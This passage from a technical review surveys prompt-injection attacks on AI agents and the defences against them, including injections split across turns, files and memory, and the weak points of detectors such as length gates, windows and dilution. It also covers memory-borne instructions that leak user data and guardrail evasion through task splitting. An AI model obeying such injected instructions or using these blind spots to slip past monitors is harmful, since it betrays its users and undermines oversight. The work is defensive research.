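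Much of this increase did not come from fragments, since only 30.4% of the conversations divided the task into smaller parts. The other 69.6% left the task intact and added a layer of indirection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4% of the divided tasks and 73.2% of the others, a difference within the margin of error. The benchmark therefore shows that agents are less safe over several turns, but not that dividing a task is worse than other ways of using those turns.

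In Li and colleagues' defence, ToolShield, the agent tests each new tool an operator adds before using it in real work. The agent reads the tool's documentation, writes test cases that might cause harm, and runs them in an isolated sandbox where mistakes do no damage. It then writes a list of safety lessons, which stays in its context during real work. ToolShield reduced attack success by about 30 percentage points on average. The largest reduction was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 22%. On 170 harmless tasks, that model refused none, and its completion rate fell only from 95.3% to 94.1%.

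On a sample of 100 multi-turn tasks, the researchers compared ToolShield with LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that checks prompts and the agent's execution. LlamaFirewall reduced attack success by only 3 percentage points. ToolShield reduced it from 88% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 81% to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. ToolShield probably did better partly because the agent, which can see the whole conversation, applies the lessons itself instead of relying on an outside filter to flag a message. A weaker agent may therefore benefit less.

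A retest by other researchers supports the size of the average effect. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), ToolShield reduced average attack success on the same benchmark from 84% to 55% across six openly available models. A defence that tracks the model's internal activations over the conversation reduced it to 25%. The study counted any final reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. This is a looser standard than completing the task, so the study's rates are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues'.

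None of this shows what happens when a third party's fragments reach an agent in different turns. The model would have both fragments in its context, as it does when they arrive in separate tool outputs, so some models would probably combine them. But the user's messages between the fragments might change what the agent does, and neither study of multi-turn tasks measured that effect.

### Sessions joined by memory

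Memory lets an agent use information from earlier sessions. A detector may scan an email when the agent first reads it, but anything the agent saves can return weeks later as a memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an injection can survive being saved and recalled.

The researchers' simulated email assistant reads one malicious email and stores an instruction from it. The instruction is to send the user's personal details to the attacker when the user later discusses a sensitive subject, such as health or tax. The researchers adapted the emails to each of four types of memory and each defence, then tested them on new cases. The memory types were a list of saved facts, a system that extracts and updates facts automatically, a searchable archive of past conversations, and a running history that drops its oldest text when full.

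With no defence and 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive conversation, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. The success rate did not steadily decline as the number of sessions grew, but the order of the harmless sessions sometimes made a large difference.

The table gives the results of four defences on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions. The ranges cover the types of memory each defence applies to. The last column is the average completion rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

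| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted content | 0–5% | 54–71% |
| Limit each saved entry to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted content or memories | 0% | 51–71% |

Blocking the agent from sending anything was the only defence that stopped every attack, but it also prevented the agent from reading an email and then replying to it. Saving only the user's messages is less restrictive, though the agent then forgets its own earlier suggestions. With the searchable archive, success on tasks that needed those suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. The best choice for an operator depends on which of these tasks its users need.

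The length limit was the weakest defence. Das and colleagues chose 80 characters because it was less than a fifth of the average length of the successful emails they had sampled. They expected the limit to break an injection into pieces that the agent would not retrieve together. It lowered attack success from 85% to 30% for the searchable archive, but success stayed at 85% for the list of saved facts. They explain that a short enough instruction fits within the limit. Eighty characters is about 20 tokens, so short text is not necessarily safe to skip.

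The instruction in this study arrives whole, in one email, and a detector has a fair chance of catching it then. The agent's memory stores it in one piece and later returns it in the system prompt, where Das and colleagues note that defences designed for tool outputs may no longer apply. The experiment is strong evidence that an instruction can cross from one session to another, but it does not test whether an agent would combine fragments saved in different sessions.

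### Split injections outside research

Chang and colleagues classified six publicly documented attacks on real products, and only one was multi-payload. It was a demonstration with no victim, in which two web pages each told the coding agent Devin to carry out part of a plan that exposed its files to the internet. Each page contained a complete instruction for its own step, so a detector that scored the pages separately would have had two chances to detect the attack. They chose the six attacks for their variety, so one in six is not an estimate of how common multi-payload attacks are.

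Task splitting by criminals is better documented. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, draws on prompt logs that AI coding tools left on attackers' computers. Some attackers divided risky work across several sessions and files. The operators of one automated toolkit, Hephaestus, gave narrow roles to more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. They compromised systems mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

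Cisco Talos attributes this to guardrails that judge each request by itself, which resembles the problem of separate scan units. The logs don't come from an experiment, and many attackers succeeded just by claiming to own the systems they targeted, so it is unclear how often splitting was necessary. Talos does not say how many attackers split their requests, and its sample includes only those who left logs. In all of these cases, the people running the tools supplied the instructions themselves.

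No public report appears to document a third party using a split injection against a real victim. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a detector that misses every fragment records no alert. Attackers may have little reason to split an instruction while whole ones still work.

The table compares the five boundaries. Its last column rates the evidence for split injections by third parties, not for task splitting.

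| Boundary | Usual scan unit | Evidence | Strength for split injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of one record | A field or a log entry | Injections split across log entries succeeded 76.4% of the time in Karanjai and colleagues' test | Moderate for log entries, untested for short fields |
| Parts of one document | A window or a retrieved passage | Chat models and agents combined fragments in long texts | Strong that some models combine them, limited on whether detectors miss them |
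| Separate files | A file or a skill | Zhu and colleagues' multi-skill attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time; one demonstration used two web pages | Moderate for skills, weak for ordinary files |
| Turns of a conversation | A message | Harmful tasks succeeded 16 points more often over several turns in Li and colleagues' test, with the user as attacker | Untested for third parties |
| Sessions joined by memory | An email or tool output on arrival, with saved text often unscanned later | Whole instructions survived 100 sessions in Das and colleagues' test | Strong for delayed instructions, untested for fragments |

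## Does scanning the assembled context close the gap?

A detector that scores several pieces of text together could catch an instruction that no single piece contains. Tests from 2026 suggest that scanning more text at once can reduce false alarms and sometimes improve recall. But none of these tests seems to have used an injection that a third party had split, so nobody has shown that wider scanning catches such an injection. Other defences restrict or check what the agent does, and some of them work even if no detector catches the instruction.

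### Ways to widen the scan

The smallest change is for the operator to join the fields of a record, with their labels and order intact, and send the detector one text instead of dozens. Short fields then need no minimum-length gate, and a label such as "Delete Test Field" reaches the detector with the rest of its record. Fragments in different records are still scanned separately.

In a rolling scan, the operator joins each new tool output to the previous few and scores them together. If each scan covers five outputs, the detector reads outputs 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on. An instruction split between outputs 3 and 6 falls within one scan, but one split between outputs 3 and 12 never does.

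The operator can also wait to scan until the agent proposes an action with consequences, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. Software pauses the tool call and gives the detector the user's request, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. The call runs only if the detector clears it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that such software must be able to reject a tool call before it runs, not just observe it.

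Reading everything before each action becomes slow in a long session, and *ActGuard* (2026) describes a way to read less. At each step, the agent's model also predicts which tools it will plausibly need next. If the agent picks a tool that wasn't predicted, ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for text that would explain the choice. If the tool was predicted, ActGuard searches for the source of the action's details, such as an address or a web link. A verifier reads the retrieved passages and some neighbouring text, along with the request, the action and the history. If it confirms that a passage is malicious, ActGuard hides that passage, has the agent choose again and repeats the check. Starting from the action could bring together fragments from distant outputs, as long as each one is recognisably related to the action.

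Finally, a language model can check the user's request against the whole session so far to see whether the agent's behaviour still serves that request. A running summary uses fewer tokens than the full history, but it may leave out a harmless-looking fragment before the rest of the instruction arrives.

Mastra's documentation describes an option to inspect only the most recent message, which avoids extra model calls for earlier history. If the operator scanned the earlier messages when they arrived, every message is still scanned, but the detector scores the new message without the earlier ones as context. Bifrost, a gateway that can send text to Google's Model Armor, waits for a streamed response to finish and then checks all of it, according to its documentation. This adds delay but avoids judging a tool call whose details are incomplete. Bifrost's check joins the pieces of one response,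 which is a much smaller task than joining a session's tool outputs.

### What wider scans cost

The table compares four scanning rules for an agent that reads 50 tool outputs of 2,000 tokens each. The last row assumes that the agent proposes consequential actions after outputs 20, 35 and 50. The delays are for a detector that reads 10,000 tokens per second, and they exclude each call's fixed time.

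| What the detector scans | Total tokens | Total delay | Delay for the longest scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output once | 100,000 | 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| The latest five, after every output | 480,000 | 48 seconds | 1 second |
| Everything so far, after every output | 2,550,000 | 255 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Everything so far, before three consequential actions | 210,000 | 21 seconds | 10 seconds |

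For *n* outputs of *L* tokens, scanning the latest *k* after each new output takes

*L* × (*kn* − *k*(*k* − 1)/2)

tokens, while scanning everything takes

*L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

The number of tokens processed grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs in a rolling scan, but roughly with the square of the number of outputs in a full scan. With 100 outputs, the rolling scan would process 980,000 tokens and the full scan 10.1 million.

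At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the 50-output session would cost between $0.10 and $2.55 to scan. Even the highest figure may be acceptable, because the agent's own model also processes the whole context at every step. If the detector costs as much per token as that model, scanning the whole context at every step roughly doubles the input cost. Caching the unchanged part of the context could make both the scanning and the agent's own processing cheaper.

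These rules help little with a small classifier that reads 512 tokens at a time. A window whose text hasn't changed gets the same score, so only windows that span two outputs add anything new. A wider scan needs a detector that can read several outputs at once, usually a prompted language model, which costs far more per token.

More scans also raise the chance of a false alarm. With 50 scans and a 1% false positive rate per scan, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39% if errors are independent. Adding a rolling scan to the existing scan of each output brings the total to 100 scans and the chance to 63%, or somewhat less if overlapping scans make the same mistakes. To keep the chance at 5%, the rate per scan would have to be about 0.1% for 50 scans and 0.05% for 100. At rates that low, PromptShield missed between a third and just over half of the attacks.

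A harmless passage that triggers an alert also stays in the context. A full scan after each later output may trigger the same alert again, so the operator needs a record of which alerts a reviewer has cleared.

### Published tests of wider scans

A detector can do better when it reads the user's question along with the retrieved text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* tested a detector that does this. Its recall was about 99%, compared with 88.8% for a ProtectAI classifier that reads only the text, and its false positive rate was less than half of the classifier's 7.0%. The first Prompt Guard, which also reads only the text, flagged 69.0% of the harmless items, many of which were documentation and how-to guides full of instructions that the user wants to read. The question helps a detector recognise these wanted instructions, which is a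 different benefit from combining fragments.

Two studies of attacks by users compared scoring each turn of a conversation separately with scoring the accumulated text. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector called JDPI with and without the user's earlier messages. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) used 2,400 conversations to test BAGEL, which combines several small classifiers, and other detectors such as ShieldGemma, a content-safety model. The BAGEL figures below are for a version that selects five classifiers.

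| Detector | Text scored together | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDPI | One user message | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| JDPI | All user messages so far | 95.8% | 22.0% |
| BAGEL | One turn | 94.6% | 89.4% |
| BAGEL | Whole conversation | 89.4% | 74.8% |
| ShieldGemma | One turn | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| ShieldGemma | Whole conversation | 16.5% | 10.0% |

JDPI raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks when it had the history. Its percentages fit a test set of 224 conversations. If that is the right size, false alarms fell from 42 to 18 and missed attacks from nine to six. The fall in false alarms is substantial, but the gain in recall would come from only three conversations.

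For BAGEL and ShieldGemma, scoring the whole conversation lowered both recall and false positives. A higher threshold would have the same effect, so it is unclear whether these detectors used the extra context. Scoring each turn separately also gives a detector more chances to flag a conversation, rightly or wrongly.

A cheaper approach is to keep the separate scores and combine them. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, used pattern rules to give each user or tool message a score from 0 to 1. The conversation's score is

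*s*ₘₐₓ + 0.45 × *m* + bonuses

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest message score and *m* is the share of messages that match any pattern. The bonuses apply when messages match several kinds of pattern, when the scores keep rising, or when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The system blocks a conversation that reaches 0.7. If all four messages in a conversation score 0.5, their average and their maximum are both 0.5, but Corll's formula gives 0.95.

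On 10,654 conversations, the formula had a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. The false positive rate is fairly credible because nearly all the harmless conversations were real ones with ChatGPT. The attacks are less realistic because Corll found no public collection of multi-turn injections and built almost all of them from sentences in a collection of jailbreak prompts. Recall was 0% on two other sets, in which the attackers used innocuous wording. Like Zhou and colleagues' summed-excess rule, the formula can add up weak evidence but needs some in the individual messages, since fragments that match no pattern add nothing to the score.

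*NEXUS* (2026) tracks the agent's behaviour over a session, including what data it has exposed, what permissions it has accumulated and how often it has attempted something unsafe. Without this record, the system caught none of 95 unsafe sessions at the critical turn. With it, the system caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. Because the system tracks actions, it might stop a split injection without recognising any of the fragments. But the sessions were written for the test and fall into a few categories that closely match what the system tracks, and 25 legitimate sessions are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 11%.

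Some suspicious patterns of behaviour are also common in ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of poisoned memory in the order of an agent's actions. It flagged 24.7% of harmless sessions when the agent could choose whether to consult its memory, and 57.6% when it had to. The detector reacted whenever an agent recalled something before sending a message, which is a normal way to write a status email.

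Most of these methods cover no more than one conversation. *Magnet* (2026) points out that multi-turn defences discard their information about past behaviour when a session ends. They would therefore not connect fragments that an agent saved to memory in different sessions.

### Can a detector recognise what it reads?

Scanning a longer text at once makes dilution worse. A 30-token sentence is 0.03% of a 100,000-token context. An operator can keep scanning each piece separately and add the joint scan, so that a complete instruction is still scored as part of a short text. This doesn't help with fragments, which may be recognisable only in the joint scan. Searching for relevant passages, as ActGuard does, is more promising because it shortens the text while keeping passages from different places.

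Prompted models can read long inputs, but they still make mistakes on single web pages. Among the leading commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate, between 3.77% and 4.84% depending on the version of the page. Recall was about 14 to 16 percentage points lower on pages converted to Markdown, even though they still contained the full injection. An operator should therefore test a joint scan on text in the same format the detector will receive.

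The objection about cost has a better answer. In the example above, running a full scan before each of the three consequential actions uses less than half as many tokens as the rolling scan, and it covers everything the agent has read. The operator must identify the consequential tools correctly, since even fetching a web page can send data out. A two-model cascade could lower the cost further, but it would detect the injection only if the cheaper model flagged the fragments as suspicious.

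A more fundamental problem is that the fragments may not form an instruction until a model works out how they fit together. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents that reason before acting decide to follow an injection during that reasoning rather than when they read it, so a scan of the context beforehand may come too early. A detector that only classifies text may never do the reasoning needed to combine the fragments into an instruction. It might also combine them but miss the harm, as GPT-oss-20b often did at its low reasoning setting in Fu and colleagues' study.

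Detection is easier when the detector sees the proposed action, because it can check whether the user's request explains that action instead of reconstructing the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that models often flag injections they would otherwise follow, which suggests that a separate check can succeed where the agent fails, although those injections were not split into pieces. The detector could still follow the injection itself, since it reads the same untrusted text. Anthropic's action classifier avoids this risk by receiving no tool outputs, but it therefore cannot see which text led to the action.

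### Limiting an agent after it reads untrusted text

Capability confinement restricts an agent's tools, so an injection can do little even if the model obeys it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that revokes some tools when the agent reads untrusted content and restores them after trusted input or in a new session. The monitor can also check the details of a call, such as whether the payee is on an allowed list. A stricter version, called a fence, revokes every tool that an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content.

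Suppose the agent in the Lyon example can also send email, and the operator treats the weather forecast as untrusted. With a fence, the agent could still suggest a raincoat after reading the forecast, but it could not send an email or change the calendar. Splitting an injection would not help the attacker, because the agent would lose those tools as soon as it read the first fragment. Length limits don't matter either, since the fence does not depend on a detector's score. Lee and colleagues mention work on confinement by Xiong and colleagues (2026) that addresses this situation, where observations cause a violation only in combination.

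A fence must also cover any tool that can change the agent's permissions. In one case in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, revoking approval for a command was not enough, because the agent could still edit the settings and grant the approval again.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines precisely what such a defence should achieve. Under its definition, an agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing about the user's data that a reference agent would not already reveal. This permits leaks that do not depend on the injection, such as when a user asks the agent to send a file to the wrong person.

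The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. As *APEX* (2026) points out, many legitimate tasks depend on untrusted information, so a defence cannot reject information just because it is untrusted. An agent behind a fence could not read an email and then reply to it. The strictest defence in Das and colleagues' test had the same drawback.

Asking a person for approval is less restrictive than revoking a tool. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives each tool a severity rating. Calls rated 8 or higher always need approval, and once untrusted text has entered the session, so do calls rated 3 or higher. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of harmless calls, as the study assumes, a harmless task that needs five approvals has about a 10% chance of having at least one call wrongly rejected. The study also assumes that 40% of harmless sessions include untrusted text, so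 the lower threshold would apply often.

Other designs separate the model that reads untrusted text from the model that chooses actions. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), this separation reduced attack success to 0% with 90% utility. Limiting the agent to a list of approved destinations also stopped every attack, but it blocked legitimate traffic to destinations not on the list. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore the untrusted material and pass short hints to a second agent that acts. The operator can trade security for usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain. This design has no formal guarantee, and if the exploring agent combined the fragments of an injection, it might pass the result on in a hint.

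*CapLite* (2026) takes security decisions away from the model. Fixed rules turn the descriptions of the agent's tools into a policy, and ordinary code enforces it. Injected text cannot add a write action, such as a payment, or direct one to a value that the user did not state. No attack succeeded on any of the fifteen models tested, in 929 episodes per model. These tests used one kind of attack, but the guarantee doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so it should also hold for instructions split into fragments. The model can still choose the wrong option from those allowed or fail to carry out an action.

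The evidence on attackers who adapt to such rules is less complete. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) concludes that the results are consistent with fixed rules outside the model being harder to defeat than detectors, but do not establish that they are.

### Checking tool inputs and outputs

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed two filters, which they called firewalls, between the agent and its tools. Both are prompted language models that receive the user's task. The input firewall removes private or unnecessary data from a tool call before the call runs. The output firewall rewrites each tool result to remove any suspected injection before the agent reads it.

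On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the output firewall reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. It caught 99.53% of the attacks and had no false positives, according to the study's error analysis. It was 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL, a defence that isolates untrusted content from the component that plans tool calls. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse, and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the removal of necessary content.

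They take the near-perfect security scores mainly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy. In the Slack tasks, 30.0% of attacks adapted to the defence succeeded against the output firewall and 75.5% against PromptArmor, which also uses a language model to find and remove injections.

The output firewall cleans each result separately, so it has the same boundaries as a detector that scores one output at a time. A fragment might survive because it looks harmless, or the firewall might drop it while rewriting the result because it is irrelevant to the user's task. The study did not test split injections.

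The input firewall acts after the agent has chosen an action, so it could remove private data from a call regardless of how the instruction arrived. It would not prevent harm that doesn't require private data, such as deleting a file. Used alone, it reduced attack success only to 18.2%.

### Running the agent twice

MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a defence based on the idea that a hijacked agent's actions depend more on what it has read than on what the user asked for. At each step, MELON runs the agent's model a second time, with the user's request replaced by a neutral task, such as summarising, and all the tool outputs so far joined into one text. If the normal run proposes a tool call similar to any call from the neutral runs, MELON treats the call as coming from the retrieved text and stops the agent.

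Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 AgentDojo cases with four kinds of attack. On GPT-4o, it reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON's second run also roughly doubled the cost of model calls.

MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that such requests are a real security risk. But many people want an agent that can work through a to-do list, and MELON cannot distinguish a list the user trusts from one an attacker has changed.

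MELON is one of the few defences described here that give a model all the tool outputs together, so it might detect an instruction split across them. The model in the second run can combine fragments as well as the agent can. But it has a different task, and Lee and colleagues' results show that fragments can work in one setting and fail in another. If the second run did not act on the fragments, MELON would find no matching tool call and would miss the attack. Zhu and colleagues tested MELON only on complete instructions.

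MELON also compares only tool calls. About 73% of the 66 missed attacks that the researchers analysed succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example when it recommended an expensive purchase. The paper's formal guarantee does not remove this limitation, because it covers a version that combines many neutral runs with independent errors, whereas the main tests used one neutral run.

The table compares these defences on GPT-4o under AgentDojo's strongest standard attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the figures for CaMeL and MELON from earlier publications, so small differences mean little.

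| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Input firewall | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Output firewall | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both firewalls | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% |

MELON's completion rate under attack is low partly because it stops the whole task when it detects an injection. The output firewall removes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue.

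More realistic tests give less encouraging results. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) turned three existing agent benchmarks into injection tests, covering personal assistants, customer service and work in a terminal. They adapted the attacks and assumed the attacker might know how the agent and its defence worked. None of the defences they tested, including MELON and CaMeL, consistently combined strong security with strong usefulness.

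Part of the difficulty is that outside text can have legitimate authority over some details of a task. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the sender of a bill is entitled to set the amount, but the sender of an unrelated email is not entitled to change it. A fence that treats both the bill and the email as untrusted would block the payment either way, while a rule that lets any retrieved text set the amount would let the email change it.

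## How should a detector with skipping rules be tested?

A detector's published accuracy usually describes only the text it scored. In three of the four datasets used in *Confidently Wrong*, the median item was 18 to 21 tokens long, and only one of the 1,251 items measured was longer than the detectors' 512-token window. Test sets like these rarely reach a size limit. Their short items could test a minimum-length gate, but not if researchers send each item straight to the classifier, because that bypasses any gate in the surrounding software. And if every attack arrives whole in one item, the test includes no instructions split across scan units.

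### How 95% recall becomes 76%

Suppose an operator's detector skips text under 20 tokens and reads only the first 2,000 tokens of anything else. The operator tests it on 1,000 injections and groups them by the length of the text that contains them.

| Length of the text | Injections | Scored | Caught | Recall on scored injections | Recall on all injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 tokens | 150 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
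| 20–200 tokens | 400 | 400 | 372 | 93% | 93% |
| 201–2,000 tokens | 350 | 350 | 343 | 98% | 98% |
| Over 2,000 tokens | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 76% |

The detector caught 95% of the injections it scored, but it never scored 200 of the 1,000 injections in the test. Its overall recall is therefore 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Both recall figures are correct, but only 0.76 counts the injections that reached the model unscored.

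The share of tokens scored would not have revealed most of this problem, because the 150 short texts hold at most about 1% of the test's tokens but account for three-quarters of the unscored injections. A test report should therefore give the share of injections scored as well as the share of tokens scored. In live traffic, where nobody knows which texts are injections, the operator can track the share of scan units scored in each length band.

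Skipping also affects the false positive rate. If the detector skips 4,000 of 10,000 harmless units and flags 60 of the rest, its false positive rate is 1% of the scored units or 0.6% of all units. Reporting recall on scored text but false positives on all text would give 95% and 0.6%, the more favorable figure in each case. Measured on the same text, the two rates are 95% and 1% for scored text, or 76% and 0.6% for all text.

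A similar choice arises when a detector has more than two verdicts. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only blocks did. The lower figure is misleading on its own because the detector referred 68.5% of all requests to a person. For the same reason, results for a detector that returns an explicit "skipped" verdict need a separate column for skips.

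The audit also found that the rule engine tested alone was not the one running in the full pipeline. An operator should test the whole system as deployed, including the software that decides which text to skip.

### Harmless text needs length bands too

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between short and long documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested a small classifier that scores overlapping 15-word windows and uses the highest score. At a fixed threshold, the classifier flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word documents, 30.6% of 100-word documents and 100% of 2,000-word documents.

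The classifier could still tell injected documents from harmless ones of the same length. With a separate threshold for each length, it caught at least 95.4% of the injections at each length and flagged none of the 500 harmless documents there. An operator who saw only the average might have replaced the detector, even though the problem was using one threshold for every length.

For a target false positive rate of α per document, and independent errors in *N* windows, the rate per window should be

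1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*)

With a target of 1%, this gives about 0.5% for a 20-word document with two windows and 0.0025% for a 2,000-word document with 398 windows. The operator would need a very large sample of harmless text to set a threshold for the 0.0025% rate directly, so it is easier to calibrate on whole documents of each length.

A threshold can also seem to transfer well when all the test documents are the same length. A threshold chosen for a 5% false positive rate on company emails produced rates of 3.6% to 8.5% on other collections cut to 100 words. On full-length government reports, the rate was 83.9%.

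### Switching each rule off

To measure how much a suppression rule weakens detection, the operator can run the same test with and without it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* used a similar design on six datasets, testing a set of pattern rules alone, with each of two new detection methods, and with both. Testing two suppression rules also takes four runs, because their effects may overlap. In the table, which continues the invented example, turning off the size limit means scoring the rest of the text in further windows.

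| Rules in force | Recall on all injections | False alarms per 10,000 harmless units |
|---|---|---|
| Length gate and size limit | 76.0% | 60 |
| Size limit only | 82.0% | 140 |
| Length gate only | 80.5% | 75 |
| Neither | 86.5% | 155 |

The gate skips 150 injections. Without it, the detector would catch only 60 of them and miss the other 90. Keeping the gate therefore means missing those 60 injections but avoiding 80 false alarms per 10,000 harmless units.

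To judge that exchange, the operator could switch the gate off and raise the threshold until false alarms fall back to 60. If recall is still above 76%, raising the threshold is the better way to suppress alerts. If it drops below 76%, the gate is better on this test, although an attacker who learns about the gate can choose to write short text.

### The operator's own traffic and whole sessions

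False positives are the easiest to measure, because an operator has plenty of harmless traffic. Liu collected harmless tool outputs by running the tool calls that solve each benchmark task, without using a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the tools' data, ran the same calls again and labelled every output that had changed as injected. An operator could do the same in a test copy of its own system.

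Liu's results suggest that detectors' ranking by false positive rate is more consistent across agents than their ranking by recall. Kendall's τ, which is about 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.67 between two agent benchmarks for false positive rate but only 0.28 for recall. The detector Sheltron caught 20.1% of the injections in the first benchmark and 95.2% in the second, while Prismor went from 72.2% to 15.2%. Liu recommends checking whether a detector's training data included the benchmark, and preferring detectors trained on inputs like those they will screen.

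A test should report each result both per scan unit and per session. False alarms add up over a session, as Liu's replayed tasks showed. Only session-level recall can count a split injection as missed, because no single unit contains the instruction. To measure it, the operator labels the whole session as an attack and counts it as caught if an alarm comes before the harmful action. The test should also include matched harmless controls, like those in the contract study.

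Recording whether the agent carried out the attack is also useful. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, a detector called PIShield correctly classified 72% of the documents in a fixed test set, barely better than the 68% from calling every document harmless. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 84%. But when each detector screened a working agent's tool outputs, the attack success rate fell from 34.3% to 9.7% with PIShield and only to 22.7% with Prompt Guard 2. These figures come from one agent and one kind of injection, which tells the model to act later when some condition is met, so they may not hold elsewhere.

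### Rankings change with the setting and the threshold

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda compared several kinds of detector. They trained each on 694 prompts and tested it on three collections from other sources. The first pairs harmful requests with ordinary instructions, so it tests for jailbreaks more than injections. The second pairs injections with harmless prompts that contain trigger words, and the third is a standard injection benchmark. The table gives recall at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, averaged over three training samples.

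| Detector | Harmful requests | Injections against trigger words | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 11.1% / 27.8% | 23.2% / 54.5% | 3.8% / 15.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 18.7% / 41.5% | 1.4% / 9.6% | 6.3% / 23.6% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 43.6% / 58.3% | 11.1% / 34.8% | 10.0% / 30.8% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 33.7% / 52.2% | 35.2% / 60.0% | 9.8% / 29.3% |

RoBERTa did best on harmful requests but was worse than simple word frequencies at telling injections from trigger words. On the trigger-word collection, the best method depended on the metric. Word frequencies had the highest macro-F1 score, which averages performance on attacks and harmless text, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at both false positive rates. An off-the-shelf scanner from the LLM Guard toolkit, which uses ProtectAI v2, caught 33.3% of the standard injections at a 5% false positive rate, but only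 0.3% of the attacks in the trigger-word collection.

Some of these rankings are uncertain, because DeBERTa's 60.0% has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three training samples, and a different sample could easily have put it behind word frequencies. The thresholds also came from the test data, which inflates the recall figures somewhat. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar text is much clearer. DeBERTa caught 74.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the test prompts came from the same sources as its training data, but only 9.8% of the standard injections. Even the 74.4% is rough, because that test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm would have meant a false positive rate of 2.5%.

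Prompt length also affected detection. On short prompts with little context, the best detector caught 28.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda recommend separate stress tests for such prompts, since averages over a whole dataset can hide failures on them.

### A common test platform

Studies use different attacks, models and documents, so their results are hard to compare. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that runs many attacks and defences through the same interface. It has separate modules for test data, attacks, defences and scoring, and users can add their own. For each defence, it reports how well the model does its normal task and how often the attack succeeds.

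The tests covered eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, including question answering, summarising and completing code. The table gives the averages with a small model, Qwen3-4B. A plain attack states the attacker's task directly, a fixed attack adds a standard template, and an adaptive attack revises the text after each failure.

| Defence | Usefulness with no attack | Plain attack succeeds | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
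|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |

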